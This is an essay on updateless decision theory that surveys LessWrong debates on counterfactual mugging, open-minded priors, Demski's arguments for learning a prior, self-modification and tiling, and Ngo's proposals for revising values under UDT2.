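Soares's *Notes on can you control the past* suggests one way to choose the adviser. Soares distinguishes his full self from the decision procedure he applies to a simple problem. A predictor who couldn't foresee what you will draw might easily foresee whether you will take one box. The full person didn't exist when the predictor made its forecast, but the procedure could have. Soares doesn't think that he, in all his detail, can control the past, but he thinks his procedure can control the future of each of its instances. This makes the simplified version of you that the predictor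 examined a natural candidate for the adviser. The approach helps less when no predictor is involved.

If a prior is like an adviser, an agent whose prior changes may still be the same agent. The person who refuses on Wednesday may be the same person who made the plan on Monday, now following a different adviser. But if she is allowed to switch whenever she dislikes the advice, following an adviser doesn't limit what she does. Unlike the replacement view, which makes the prior part of the agent's identity, the adviser picture needs a separate rule for when switching is legitimate.

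*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes updateless behaviour as loyalty to one's past self. The agent makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. The author argues that this gives the same recommendations as FDT without the claim that each resulting act is rational, but prefers the usual account.

The post tests loyalty to one's past self on a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must open one of two transparent boxes. The right one holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. The left one holds a live bomb if a predictor expected you to choose right, and nothing if it expected you to choose left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Judged by your prior probabilities, the best policy is to choose left, unless you consider burning to death more than about a trillion trillion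 times as bad as a few hours of cleaning. But now you see a bomb in the left box, and loyalty to your past self means burning to death. The essay's description in terms of separate agents is quite convincing here, since the person who sees the bomb would die so that an earlier person could expect to avoid a few hours of cleaning.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In both the $2 toss and the bomb case, the person who sticks to the policy is worse off for doing so. The symmetric game that Leong and Cousin_it devised, called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, doesn't have this feature. Omega asks for $100 on either face, and the $10,000 depends only on what you would have done on the other:

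| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

If you treat your choice in the other branch as fixed, refusing always leaves you $100 better off. But if you reason this way in both branches, you end up with nothing in each instead of $9,900. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, with the two branches of the coin toss as the prisoners.

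The circularity charge doesn't apply to this comparison, because nobody has to adopt the standard of the agent before the toss to see that paying on both faces is better than refusing on both. If the agent pays on both, the person who sees heads ends up with $9,900, counting only what happens on heads, and the person who sees tails ends up with the same amount, counting only what happens on tails.

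LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging presents the symmetric game as a demonstration that one should consider the other branch as well as one's own. Everyone who ignores the other branch ends up poorer in that game, but the same doesn't hold for the $2 toss. Demski calls cases like the symmetric game "all-upside", because the agent making the decision gains from being updateless. Counterfactual mugging is "mixed-upside", because the gain goes to other possible selves, and *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that the agent no longer even believes in them. A decision theory can be updateless in all-upside cases without being updateless in mixed-upside ones.

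The game also doesn't show that the two branches contain the same agent. Leong commented under the essay that the game limits how far you can regard yourself as disconnected from agents in other branches, but allowed that they might be independent agents whose choices are linked. Even a weak link can make paying the better choice. If c is the probability that your counterpart would pay given that you pay, and d is the probability given that you refuse, then paying is worth 10,000c − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000d, so paying is better whenever c exceeds d by more than one percentage point. An evidential decision theorist who cares only about the money in her own branch would then pay. So would a selfish Bob on heads and a selfish Clare on tails, if they made decisions in similar enough ways. In the $2 toss, no such link can help Clare, because she receives nothing on tails whatever Bob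 would do.

One participant in a discussion of the game objected to Leong's argument because the payer acts to benefit her current self and needn't care about her counterpart at all. A defender of the game conceded this and suggested raising the request on tails to $200, so that paying on heads would no longer imply paying on tails. The different stakes might weaken the link, but a difference of just over two percentage points would still make paying on tails worthwhile. Someone else pointed out that the counterparts see different faces of the coin, so their choices may not be linked at all. In that case the evidential agent refuses, while UDT1.1 still pays because it chooses for both branches at once.

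In the higher-stakes version in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega asks for $1 and does you $1 million of damage if it predicted that you would have refused had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays loses $1, and someone who always refuses loses $1 million. After one reader suggested that giving in to threats might encourage more of them, Leong added that nobody will ever know and that Omega will never do it again.

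A sceptic answered that the other self doesn't exist, so nobody can suffer for what that self would have done. Another commenter replied that Omega's prediction, though about a hypothetical choice, is a fact in the actual world. It was accurate because Omega knew how the sceptic makes decisions, and the sceptic had just announced that he would refuse. So the damage happens to him, in his own branch, even if the other branch never exists and the person in it would have been someone else.

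## The view that an agent can revise its prior and remain updateless

If following a prior is like following an adviser, an agent can change priors and stay the same agent, but something has to stop it from switching whenever it dislikes the advice. Macé and colleagues propose that an agent may replace its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, but not because it has seen how a coin landed. They also require the new prior to be the one the agent should have started with.

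### What revising a prior involves

Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. Macé and colleagues give the example of someone who discovers a crucial rule midway through a board game. Before the discovery, the player had no probability for the rule at all.

Conditioning can't give any probability to a possibility that the prior left out. So if an agent was certain that either X or Y was true, and then thinks of a third possibility, Z, it has to form a new prior over all three. Macé and colleagues call this revising.

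On this view, an agent has open-minded priors if, whenever its awareness grows, it adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at "time 0", the point from whose perspective it decided to be updateless. The new prior covers every possibility the agent is now aware of, but it leaves out what the agent has observed since time 0. So an agent that has seen tails can't avoid paying Omega by raising its prior probability of tails, because seeing tails doesn't show that it should have expected tails beforehand.

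The definition doesn't determine the new probabilities. A popular proposal called reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios between the old probabilities the same. If X had 0.6 and Y had 0.4, and the agent decides to give Z a probability of 0.5, then X drops to 0.3 and Y to 0.2. But the proposal doesn't specify how much Z should get. Its critics add that the ratios may need to change too, since thinking of Z can bear on whether X is more likely than Y. Macé and colleagues leave these questions open and take a method for setting priors as an input to their model.

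They distinguish three ways of being updateless when awareness can grow.

- A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. It is dynamically consistent, but its prior may omit something important. Its plan can even turn out to be impossible, for instance if the newly discovered rule forbids the move it planned.
- An ex-ante optimal open-minded agent revises its prior and then follows the best available policy by the revised prior. A policy is available if it agrees with everything the agent has done so far.
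- An unexploitable open-minded agent does the same unless revising would let an adversary exploit it. In that case it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

### Alice's game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The first driver to visibly throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve or crash. An agent that others know to be updateless has a similar advantage. Macé and colleagues worry that this advantage could push early AI systems into commitments before they have thought of everything that matters.

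In their version, a predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. Alice sees its move and then makes her own. A normal predictor chooses its best response to her policy, so it swerves if she would dare regardless and dares if she would swerve when dared. A "crazy" predictor always dares. (It needn't be irrational. It might just like crashing.)

Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. If the predictor swerves, her best response is to dare, so the only open question is how she should respond if it dares. Let p be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

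| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving when dared is the better policy if p exceeds 1/10. At p = 0.05, always daring is better, with an expected value of −0.5, so an updateless Alice who sees the predictor dare will dare too and crash. An updateful Alice would swerve whatever the value of p, because once the predictor has dared, swerving is worth −1 and daring is worth −10.

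Now suppose that Alice has never thought of a crazy predictor. As far as she can see, always daring is worth 0 and swerving when dared is worth −1, so she plans to dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve. But the predictor dares, and only then does it occur to her that some predictors might dare regardless. (She might instead have wondered whether her eyes had deceived her, but Macé and colleagues assume that she thinks of the crazy predictor.)

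If she treats the two types as equally likely, she sets p = 1/2. Under this revised prior, always daring is worth −5 and swerving when dared is still worth −1, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues call the even split unrealistic and suggest that she might do better to ask what kinds of evolutionary process could have produced her opponent.

She swerves, as an updateful agent would, but for a different reason. She compares −1 with −5, the average payoff of daring over both types of predictor, rather than with the −10 she would now get from daring. If she had concluded that p should have been 0.05 all along, she would have dared, even though she was now aware of crazy predictors and had just seen a predictor dare that was either crazy or a normal one imitating a crazy one.

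### How a normal predictor exploits the revision

A normal predictor foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors, set p = 1/2 and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if it pays an adversary to increase the agent's awareness and then prefers a policy that does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have done. In Chicken, Alice can avoid this only by always daring, so the unexploitable agent behaves like the closed-minded one. That policy is worth −5 under the revised prior. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can guarantee that it is both unexploitable and ex-ante optimal, and they think optimality matters more.

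A commenter on their post objected that open-mindedness does not solve the problem of agents racing to commit. Someone can threaten an open-minded agent in a way it had never imagined, and the agent gives in once the threat makes it aware of the new possibility. Agents would then race to behave strangely to influence one another's priors.

The defence was that Alice would have done no better if she had been aware of everything from the start. With p = 1/2 she would have planned to swerve when dared, and a normal predictor would have exploited her in the same way. On this view, revising your prior only gives others an incentive to tell you things you would have wanted to know at the start. The critic still objected that a person who gives in to threats is exploitable, even if they would have chosen to give in from the beginning.

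The defence shows that Alice loses the 1 because of her prior, not because she revised it. But it assumes she revises correctly. A predictor that wants her to swerve only needs to get p above 1/10, and she chooses p just after a dare that may have frightened her into overestimating it. If her considered view would have been 0.05, the predictor benefits from a mistake that a closed-minded agent would not have made.

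Another commenter suggested that Alice could have reserved some probability for all her specific hypotheses being wrong. This might make her more cautious about committing. But once she thinks of a specific hypothesis she had missed, she must still decide whether to judge her policies by the old prior or a revised one.

### Whether an agent can reconstruct its prior

The critic of the race to commit had a deeper worry: "This whole reconstructed-prior business seems fishy to me." To reconstruct her prior, Alice must remove what she has observed and keep what she has learned by thinking, and the critic doubted that anyone can separate the two cleanly. This can be hard, as in the Chicken example, where the predictor's dare gives Alice the idea of a crazy predictor but is also, for someone who had planned always to dare, very strong evidence that she is facing one. Alice has to work out what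 probability she should have assigned to a crazy predictor if she had thought of one without the dare.

Mathematics makes the separation even harder. Suppose Omega bases its demand on whether a mathematical claim is true, and the agent first thinks of the claim when it reads a proof. The agent then has to say how likely the claim was before it knew any of the reasoning. Someone replied to the critic that nobody knows how to assign such probabilities, which is a problem for every theory that relies on them. That seems right, but an open-minded agent faces the problem each time its awareness grows, rather than once, as an agent with a fixed prior does.

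Another commenter found the approach sound and pointed to an earlier paper by the philosopher Chris Meacham, *Binding and Its Consequences*. As the commenter recalled it, agents in Meacham's account estimate their initial credences and carry out their part of the plan that was best according to those credences. The paper doesn't discuss awareness growth. In a reply, someone proposed reading the initial credences as the ones an agent should have had if it had been more aware, so that they change whenever its awareness grows.

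That reading only partly addresses the suspicion. While a person who has forgotten how confident they once were can try to estimate it, Alice can't estimate her earlier credence in a crazy predictor because she had no such credence. She has to decide what it ought to have been, which requires a standard for good priors.

### Demski's case for learning which prior is correct

Alice revises because she has thought of something new. Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revise when they discover better principles for setting priors, but do not settle whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) goes further and argues that an agent must sometimes let ordinary evidence change the prior it uses to judge policies.

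Demski's opening example is a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega tosses one coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks for $100. It then returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that you would pay on tails. Under the prior, each weekly payment has an expected value of $4,950, as in the original problem, so an agent following UDT keeps paying. After a hundred weeks, you have paid $10,000 because of a single toss that landed tails. He expects many people to feel foolish by then, and more so if Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin.

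Several readers did not share this intuition and were happy to keep paying. One compared the case to a single demand for a recurring payment. Demski accepted in the comments that the example persuades only those who already have the intuition, and said his other example, Lizard World, makes the point better.

The inhabitants of Lizard World value updateful behaviour for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to act updatefully elsewhere. Suppose an agent's prior gives a probability of one half each to ending up there and ending up on Earth, where Omega plays its usual game. A policy of paying Omega is worth 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475. If the lizards' reward is worth $6,000, a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × $6,000 = $3,000. If the agent then finds itself on Earth, it still refuses, however strong its evidence that it is there, because refusing was best by its prior.

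The lizards have the same effect as Nomega, the being that rewards people for refusing Omega, but here the agent was aware of them from the beginning and took them too seriously. Demski concludes that UDT pays Omega only if nothing else in the prior interferes, and he thinks this is a large assumption. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will include some very odd possibilities.

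Readers raised two doubts about this. The first was that any Bayesian can have a bad prior. For example, an updateful agent might never eat apples because it believes in a god who rewards people after death for not eating them. Demski agreed, but thought that UDT faces both this problem and the lizards, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. The second doubt was that worlds which reward updateful behaviour might be balanced by worlds which punish it. Demski admitted overstating the case, but still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel out, and expected a UDT agent with a careless broad prior to be swayed in many situations by worlds it isn't in.

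Demski offers two conditions that an agent might meet in order to learn. Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, P₁ the result of conditioning P₀ on its first observation, P₂ the result of conditioning P₀ on its first two observations, and so on.

- Learning-UDT requires that for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ.
- Eventual Learning requires that at each step t, the agent follows UDT using the probabilities it would have after f(t) observations, where f(t) grows without limit.

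For example, an agent could meet Eventual Learning by always judging policies from the beliefs it held a year ago. Without the delay, it would be updateful. Suppose it makes one observation a week, and the first is that Omega's coin landed tails. It pays for 52 weeks, a total of $5,200, and then stops, because its year-old beliefs now include that the coin landed tails. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, because a year ago it didn't know how this week's coin would land. After a year on Earth, it stops trying to please the lizards.

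No agent can satisfy Learning-UDT when Omega keeps using one coin, because paying for ever is optimal under P₀ and refusing is optimal under P₁. An agent can satisfy it only if its prior limits how much the payoffs in one branch depend on its behaviour in another. Demski doesn't know whether such a prior can still be broad enough to learn from, and he isn't sure that rationality requires Eventual Learning. His main claim is that people who apply UDT to a decision problem assume the agent has learned what the problem is, and that UDT doesn't guarantee it can.

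This goes beyond what Alice does, because she never conditions on the dare. An agent that stops paying because a year has passed has conditioned on the coin, only later than an updateful agent would.

Demski also considers a compromise in which an agent's possible branches bargain with one another, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and the forum user Diffractor. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will ask you for $100 five times. A policy of paying k times leaves you with 500 + 10,000k dollars on heads and 500 − 100k on tails. One standard solution to bargaining problems picks the policy that maximizes the product of the two amounts. The product is 4.2 million for one payment, 6.15 million for two, 6.1 million for three and zero for five, so the best policy is to pay twice and then refuse. Demski presents this only as a toy example, and notes that in an ordinary counterfactual mugging the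 tails branch gets nothing from the deal and so has no reason to bargain.

His argument for revising the prior itself comes from a different thought experiment. Suppose people know exactly what they value and can build an AI that follows UDT. They want it to use the human prior, but they have only narrowed that down to two candidates, Q and R. The AI will be able to find out which is right. Suppose the right one is Q, and that giving even half the weight to R would lead to a catastrophe by Q's standards. People would then want the AI to discover that Q is correct and drop R, rather than keep giving weight to both because it had once been unsure.

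Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI. They are still finding out which prior is correct, so they should revise their own as they learn more. By "correct" he means the prior people would endorse by some standard for priors, not the one they happen to have. He thinks such a standard must go beyond accuracy, because it seems right to give Omega's coin even odds even though the coin in fact lands one way or the other.

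A reader doubted that the AI needs to revise anything. Suppose one of two envelopes contains $100, opening the other costs you $10,000, and a long computation would show which is which. A UDT agent that gives each possibility a probability of one half will choose the policy of doing the computation and then opening the right envelope. If it has no time for the computation, it will leave both closed, and in either case its prior stays the same.

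Demski answered that this works because what the agent should do if the money is in the left envelope doesn't depend on what it would do if the money were in the right one. It can fail if R gives weight to worlds where the payoffs depend on what the AI does when Q is correct, as the lizards' rewards depend on what people do on Earth. He calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If a well-chosen prior could exclude them, ordinary UDT might be able to learn which candidate was right, and this argument for revising would be much weaker.

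*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* includes a dialogue with an imagined critic, who argues that an agent can't help trusting its own prior because it knows of nothing more accurate. Demski replies that you can think someone else's beliefs are more accurate than yours without knowing what those beliefs are. You might trust a doctor in this way, and your probabilities would then satisfy

P(X | the doctor's credence in X is y) = y

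The critic points out that you can treat the doctor's opinion as evidence without changing your prior. But your prior then has to cover every opinion the doctor might hold. Demski doubts that an agent's prior can contain every set of beliefs the agent might later trust, especially if those beliefs are at least as complex as the agent's own.

### Whether a reviser would choose to stop revising

The critic's main objection is that an agent which expects to revise its prior has a reason to prevent the revision. For example, an agent that judges policies from year-old beliefs might learn before the coin toss that Omega will use the result forever. It can then foresee that if the coin lands tails, it will stop paying after 52 weeks, even though each later payment would be worth $4,950 by its present prior. If it could, it would rewrite itself so that its prior never changed, which seems to show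 that its way of deciding is a poor one.

Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. They think this could happen only if revising takes more computation, if the agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if others respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents. For instance, other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

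Demski replied that the objection holds agents that revise their priors to a standard that UDT might not meet. A decision theory "tiles" if agents that use it have no motive to change it. Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles. He suspected that a UDT agent with a broad prior would modify itself, because it could see, as he could, that UDT has trouble learning.

The part of this reply about theorems is now out of date. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched a proof that UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that the world is "fair", which means that the value of a policy depends only on how the agent behaves and not on whether it rewrote itself to behave that way. So for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the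 same value.

They don't find this result very satisfying, because an agent that chooses everything in one calculation never has to trust its later decisions. For the original UDT1, which chooses one action at a time, they also had to assume that the agent avoids coordination failures like the one in the $10-or-$20 game.

A commenter on Demski's essay had argued that UDT would probably not preserve itself, drawing on an example from Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* In the example, Alice and Bob are evidential decision theorists who each choose a successor. Each successor then decides whether to pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either a program that never pays or an updateless agent that will almost certainly make the same choice as any updateless agent Bob deploys. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob will deploy an updateless agent.

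The updateless successor will pay, because it values paying at 0.5 × 10 − 1 = $4 and not paying at about nothing. But Alice believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob's side will do. She therefore expects a successor that pays to just lose her $1, so she deploys the program that never pays.

The commenter applied this to a UDT agent and its later decisions. A later decision may be correlated with things that the earlier one isn't correlated with. The earlier agent wouldn't want its later self to act on those correlations, so it would have a reason to modify its later self.

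Cases like this don't satisfy the fairness assumption. A program that never pays and an updateless agent that decides not to pay behave identically, but Alice would expect different amounts of money from them, because only the updateless agent's refusal is evidence that Bob's successor will refuse too. Demski replied in the comments that any proof of this kind needs assumptions, and that it was natural for UDT to need one that rules out such cases. The commenter agreed that the assumption would be enough but thought it was a big one. A person who programs an AI to do something probably makes that decision very differently from how the AI decides whether to do it a thousand years later.

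The theorem is a weak reason to keep a prior fixed, even where it holds. It assumes that every policy is valued by a single prior, so it doesn't cover an agent that thinks of something its prior left out. It also applies to bad priors. If the world is fair, an agent that gives Lizard World a probability of one half has no motive to change itself, and it will keep refusing Omega because refusing would please lizards it knows it will never meet.

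*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* accepts that a sufficiently powerful agent would want to stop updating, but only for future decisions. It finds no strong reason for the agent to disregard what it has already learned. If the agent stops updating before it knows as much as its builders do about which world they live in, it will make sacrifices for worlds that they know aren't real. The paper favors either preventing the agent from modifying itself at that stage or designing it so that it doesn't want to. A person who wants to follow UDT should start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know now.

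Revising a prior can still be unsafe. A reader of Demski's essay asked why nobody could punish an agent for finding out which prior it endorses, since a predictor could use that fact like any other fact about the world. The reader thought no general rule could separate safe revisions from dangerous ones. Demski was willing to assume that such punishments don't occur in order to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory also worked tolerably well when they do.

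### Whether the reviser is one agent

According to the replacement view, the agent that planned always to dare stopped existing when the prior changed to one with p = 1/2. A new agent with a different prior declined to carry out Alice's plan, which she had not revised.

In their definitions, Macé and colleagues assume that the agent is the same agent throughout. They ask what prior she should have had at time 0, and they restrict her to policies consistent with her past actions. They don't argue that she is the same agent, and a replacement theorist could do the same calculations without assuming it. The new agent would ask what prior its predecessor should have had, and treat its predecessor's actions as fixed.

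A replacement theorist could also count Alice as one agent by requiring her principles, rather than her prior, to stay fixed. Macé and colleagues like the idea that an agent has principles that assign a prior to every state of awareness it might be in. In their formal model, an agent's history includes what it is aware of as well as what it has observed, so Alice's policy has separate entries for seeing a dare while unaware of crazy predictors and while aware of them. If her principles never change, thinking of crazy predictors only determines which entry applies, much as an observation does in UDT1.1. The agent that uses year-old beliefs could count as one agent in the same way, since its original prior and its delay never change.

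But this gives up the claim that the prior is a fixed part of what the agent is. It also fails if the agent's principles change. Suppose Alice sets p = 1/2 by treating both types of predictor as equally likely, then decides that this was naive. She considers how such predictors might have evolved and settles on p = 1/20, which makes always daring the best policy again. Macé and colleagues explicitly allow an agent's principles to change as it reflects, and Demski thinks that people are still working theirs out. To keep Alice as one agent, a replacement theorist would have to find a further rule that governed the change in her principles and had been hers all along. If the theorist can't state such a rule, there is again no test for telling a discovery from a replacement.

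## The view that values, too, should be open to revision

Macé and colleagues let an updateless agent revise its prior, but they don't settle whether it may also revise its utility function. Richard Ngo raised that question on LessWrong while discussing UDT2, a proposed successor to UDT1.1. In his summary, a UDT2 agent chooses a policy from an earlier state of knowledge but ranks policies by its present utility function. An agent that reasons from an early enough state of knowledge doesn't even know who or where it is. Ngo asked, "how are you meant to know what you care about?"

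He proposed that the agent also go back to its earlier values, including its earlier preferences about how its values should develop. A change of utility function could then be part of the agent's plan.

### What UDT2 was for

Ngo's summary differs from Wei Dai's original version, which Dai posted to a mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Dai was trying to solve a problem about thinking time. Two UDT agents, A and B, play a prisoner's dilemma once. A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation, while B has vastly more. B will therefore probably simulate A to work out its move, and then defect. A would do better to rewrite itself early on as a program, K, that simulates the original A and B and cooperates only if both of them turn into K within a time limit. If B foresees this, it also does best to become K, because otherwise A will defect.

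An agent using UDT2 chooses which program to become and how long to think before becoming it. It pauses at intervals to estimate the expected utility of becoming each program at that moment, and one of the options is equivalent to thinking longer. It then becomes the program with the highest estimate and runs it on the full input.

Dai's agent knows little when it chooses because it hasn't thought for long, and its utility function doesn't change. In Ngo's version, the agent's present knowledge is Y and its present utility function is U, but it chooses its policy P from an earlier state of knowledge X. The puzzle arises because the knowledge and values used in the choice come from different times. Dai's version avoids this puzzle, but a person who wants to follow UDT can't, because people acquire their values over time.

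### Choosing how one's values will change

Ngo began by supposing that the agent in X doesn't know the present utility function. The agent could then choose a policy P(Y, U), which takes the utility function as a second input and gives an action for each combination of knowledge and values. But to rank such policies, the agent has to add up results measured by different utility functions, and Ngo noted that there is no canonical way to do this.

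For example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it will come to value only paperclips or only lollipops. One policy would give it 10 paperclips in the first case and 2 lollipops in the second, and another would give it 4 paperclips or 6 lollipops. If a paperclip counts as much as a lollipop, the policies have expected utilities of 6 and 5. If a lollipop counts double, they have expected utilities of 7 and 8, so the second policy is better. The agent's later preferences don't determine which scale is right, because doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change how it ranks options.

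Ngo next suggested that the agent in X should also choose a value-learning rule, V, which turns each state of knowledge Y into a utility function V(Y) in a way that allows comparisons. The agent would choose the P and V that give P's actions the highest average score by V(Y) across the states it expects to reach. He later added a correction saying that this doesn't work, without explaining why. One problem is that the agent can choose a V that makes high scores easy to get. For example, if V(Y) assigns every outcome a utility of a million for every Y, the agent scores a million whatever it does.

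In the corrected proposal, the agent goes back to earlier preferences U′ as well as earlier knowledge X, and chooses P and V to maximize U′. These include preferences about how its values should evolve. For instance, someone who wants experience to shape their values can reject the undemanding rule because it makes experience irrelevant. The earlier agent may in effect tell the later one to change its utility function. Ngo admitted that this seems "kinda wacky", but asked whether it was any weirder than being told to change one's policy. He thought it brought UDT closer to an ethical theory.

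Under this proposal, an agent can change its utility function and remain the same agent, because U′ can provide for the change just as a policy provides for an observation. But U′ now has the role that the fixed utility function had before, so Ngo's original question applies to it too. An agent that has forgotten who it is may not know its earlier preferences either. Ngo ended up suspicious of the idea of returning to a less informed agent and letting it make commitments.

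Another participant suggested going back to a state with only a little less knowledge, and applying the resulting policy only to the medium-term future. They argued that policies made in great ignorance are less likely to suit the agent's situation. This approach would also make Ngo's puzzle milder, because the agent would still know most of what it cares about.

### The paperclip maker and the lollipop maker

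One critic objected that an agent unsure of its values would keep making sacrifices for possible worlds where it cares a lot about things that are easy to produce. Ngo thought this was sometimes fine. Suppose lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard to make in world L, and the reverse is true in world P. You want only paperclips, and you discover that you are in L. A lollipop maker tells you that, before it knew which world this was, it committed to giving all its resources to paperclip makers in P, as long as they would give it all of theirs in L. It now asks you for all your resources.

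For example, suppose each maker has one unit of resources, enough to make ten of the easy product or one of the hard product.

| | World P | World L | Average if the worlds are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips without the trade | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Paperclips with the trade | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Lollipops without the trade | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Lollipops with the trade | 0 | 20 | 10 |

As in counterfactual mugging, you only lose by going through with the trade in the world you are in, here by giving up one paperclip, but the policy of trading was better by your prior. If P has probability q, the paperclip maker expects 1 + 9q paperclips without the trade and 20q with it, so it gains when q exceeds 1/11. The lollipop maker gains when q is below 10/11. The critic pointed out that the answer depends on the prior and that there is no privileged way to choose one.

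This supports Ngo's proposal only in part. Each maker measures its gain in its own product, so nobody has to weigh paperclips against lollipops. But a single agent that doesn't yet know which of the two it will value has to weigh them, unless one policy is better by both standards.

Ngo didn't think you should accept every such deal. He thought it would be "nuts to agree" if a pain maximizer observed that pain is easier to create than pleasure in this world and asked for all your resources. The critic replied that an agent which purely maximizes expected value takes any deal its beliefs favour. If its beliefs never favour bad deals, the problem has only moved from how it makes decisions to how it forms beliefs.

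Ngo gave no rule for telling the two deals apart, but one follows from the same arithmetic. If paperclips become units of pleasure and lollipops become units of pain, and you mind a unit of pain w times as much as you value a unit of pleasure, the trade has an expected value of 10 − 10w. Refusing it has an expected value of 5.5 − 5.5w, because the pain maximizer still makes pain in both worlds. The trade is worse whenever w is greater than 1. The paperclip maker gains from its deal because it doesn't mind lollipops. This doesn't answer the critic's general worry, since an agent with strange enough beliefs could still accept terrible bargains.

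### Whether learning one's values is just another observation

The critic also argued that UDT needs no change to handle new values. The agent can let U stand for whatever is really valuable and treat V's output as one more observation, like a number seen "in the corner of your eye". It then follows the policy with the highest expected U. Dogs or apples matter to it only as ways of getting U, and it may later discover which provides more.

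Demski has discussed an example of this. An AI gives equal probability to a world where only puppies have value and a world where only rainbows do, and it will find out which world it is in. Making puppies in the puppy world is worth 90, and making rainbows in the rainbow world is worth 100. Always making puppies has an expected value of 45, always making rainbows has an expected value of 50, and making whichever is valuable in the AI's world has an expected value of 95. The best policy responds to the evidence about values, just as the forecaster's policy responds to the balls from the urn.

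This can fail because candidate values, like candidate priors, can be nosy neighbors. Suppose that if only puppies matter, puppies in the rainbow world matter as much as those in the puppy world, and likewise for rainbows. Always making puppies is then worth 0.5 × 180 = 90, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100, and making whichever the evidence favours is still worth 95. The AI therefore makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter.

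Demski addresses this conflict between UDT and value learning in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He treats the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they don't reach a deal, each gets what the updateful policy would give it, and the agent picks the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback. In the nosy version of the example, the fallback is 90 by the puppy standard and 100 by the rainbow standard. Making rainbows everywhere would change these to 0 and 200, which is a loss by the puppy standard. No policy is a gain by both standards, so the AI can keep making puppies where puppies matter.

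Whether this is an improvement depends on what the even split between puppies and rainbows represents. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* accepts that the AI should maximize rainbows if the split is the best description of people's preferences, but distinguishes this from a case in which the split expresses people's credences about true values they can't yet articulate. In that case the AI has something to learn, and a rule that ignores the evidence would be bad.

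Ngo replied to the critic that people have no channel through which they directly observe their utility function. They can learn about their values from experience only if they have some way of interpreting it, which V provides. The critic agreed, but said that once someone supplies V, ordinary UDT can run on top of it. Even if V is as general as "run a copy of me thinking about ethics", the agent has chosen it at the start and treats the results as observations.

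The critic regarded this as a weakness of the model, which describes values that have already "crystallized", while real agents build up their values gradually as their concepts and ways of planning change. Putting the whole process inside V hides what needs explaining. Choosing V by U′ doesn't avoid the objection, because an agent can hardly have detailed preferences about how to form values that involve concepts it doesn't have yet.

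Ngo later suggested a looser model, in which an agent consists of several subagents that vote on what to do. A commitment is a subagent that keeps its vote but no longer updates. It will sometimes vote stupidly, and the agent has to keep storing it. Ngo compared this to trauma. A person who gets very angry when mistreated in a certain way is harder to mistreat in that way, even though they may have developed the reaction too early to find a better one. In this model, an agent's old values can keep some influence without controlling everything the agent later wants.

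### An agent that reads its goal from its environment

Some agents' goals depend on their surroundings by design. A LessWrong commenter contrasted an ordinary optimizer, whose builders write its whole goal into it, with a "corrigible" agent, which looks to its environment for the data that define its goal. If builders wanted an ordinary optimizer to pursue what humanity would want on reflection, they would have to write the content of modern civilization, including its people, into the goal. A corrigible agent needs only a short instruction to work out the goal from the world. But it never has the whole world available, so it always acts under some uncertainty about its goal.

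If such an agent tries to be updateless, it returns to a state in which it knows less and can work out only an approximate goal. From there it could learn more in various ways, each leading to a better-informed version of itself that sees a different environment and so has a different goal. In ordinary UDT, by contrast, the possible versions of an agent differ in what they know but share a utility function.

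The commenter described the agent's less informed version as coordinating a coalition of its better-informed versions. It works out a game-theoretic solution for those that listen to it. A better-informed version leaves the coalition if it stops listening, and the commenter suggested this as a natural way to limit how updateless the agent is.

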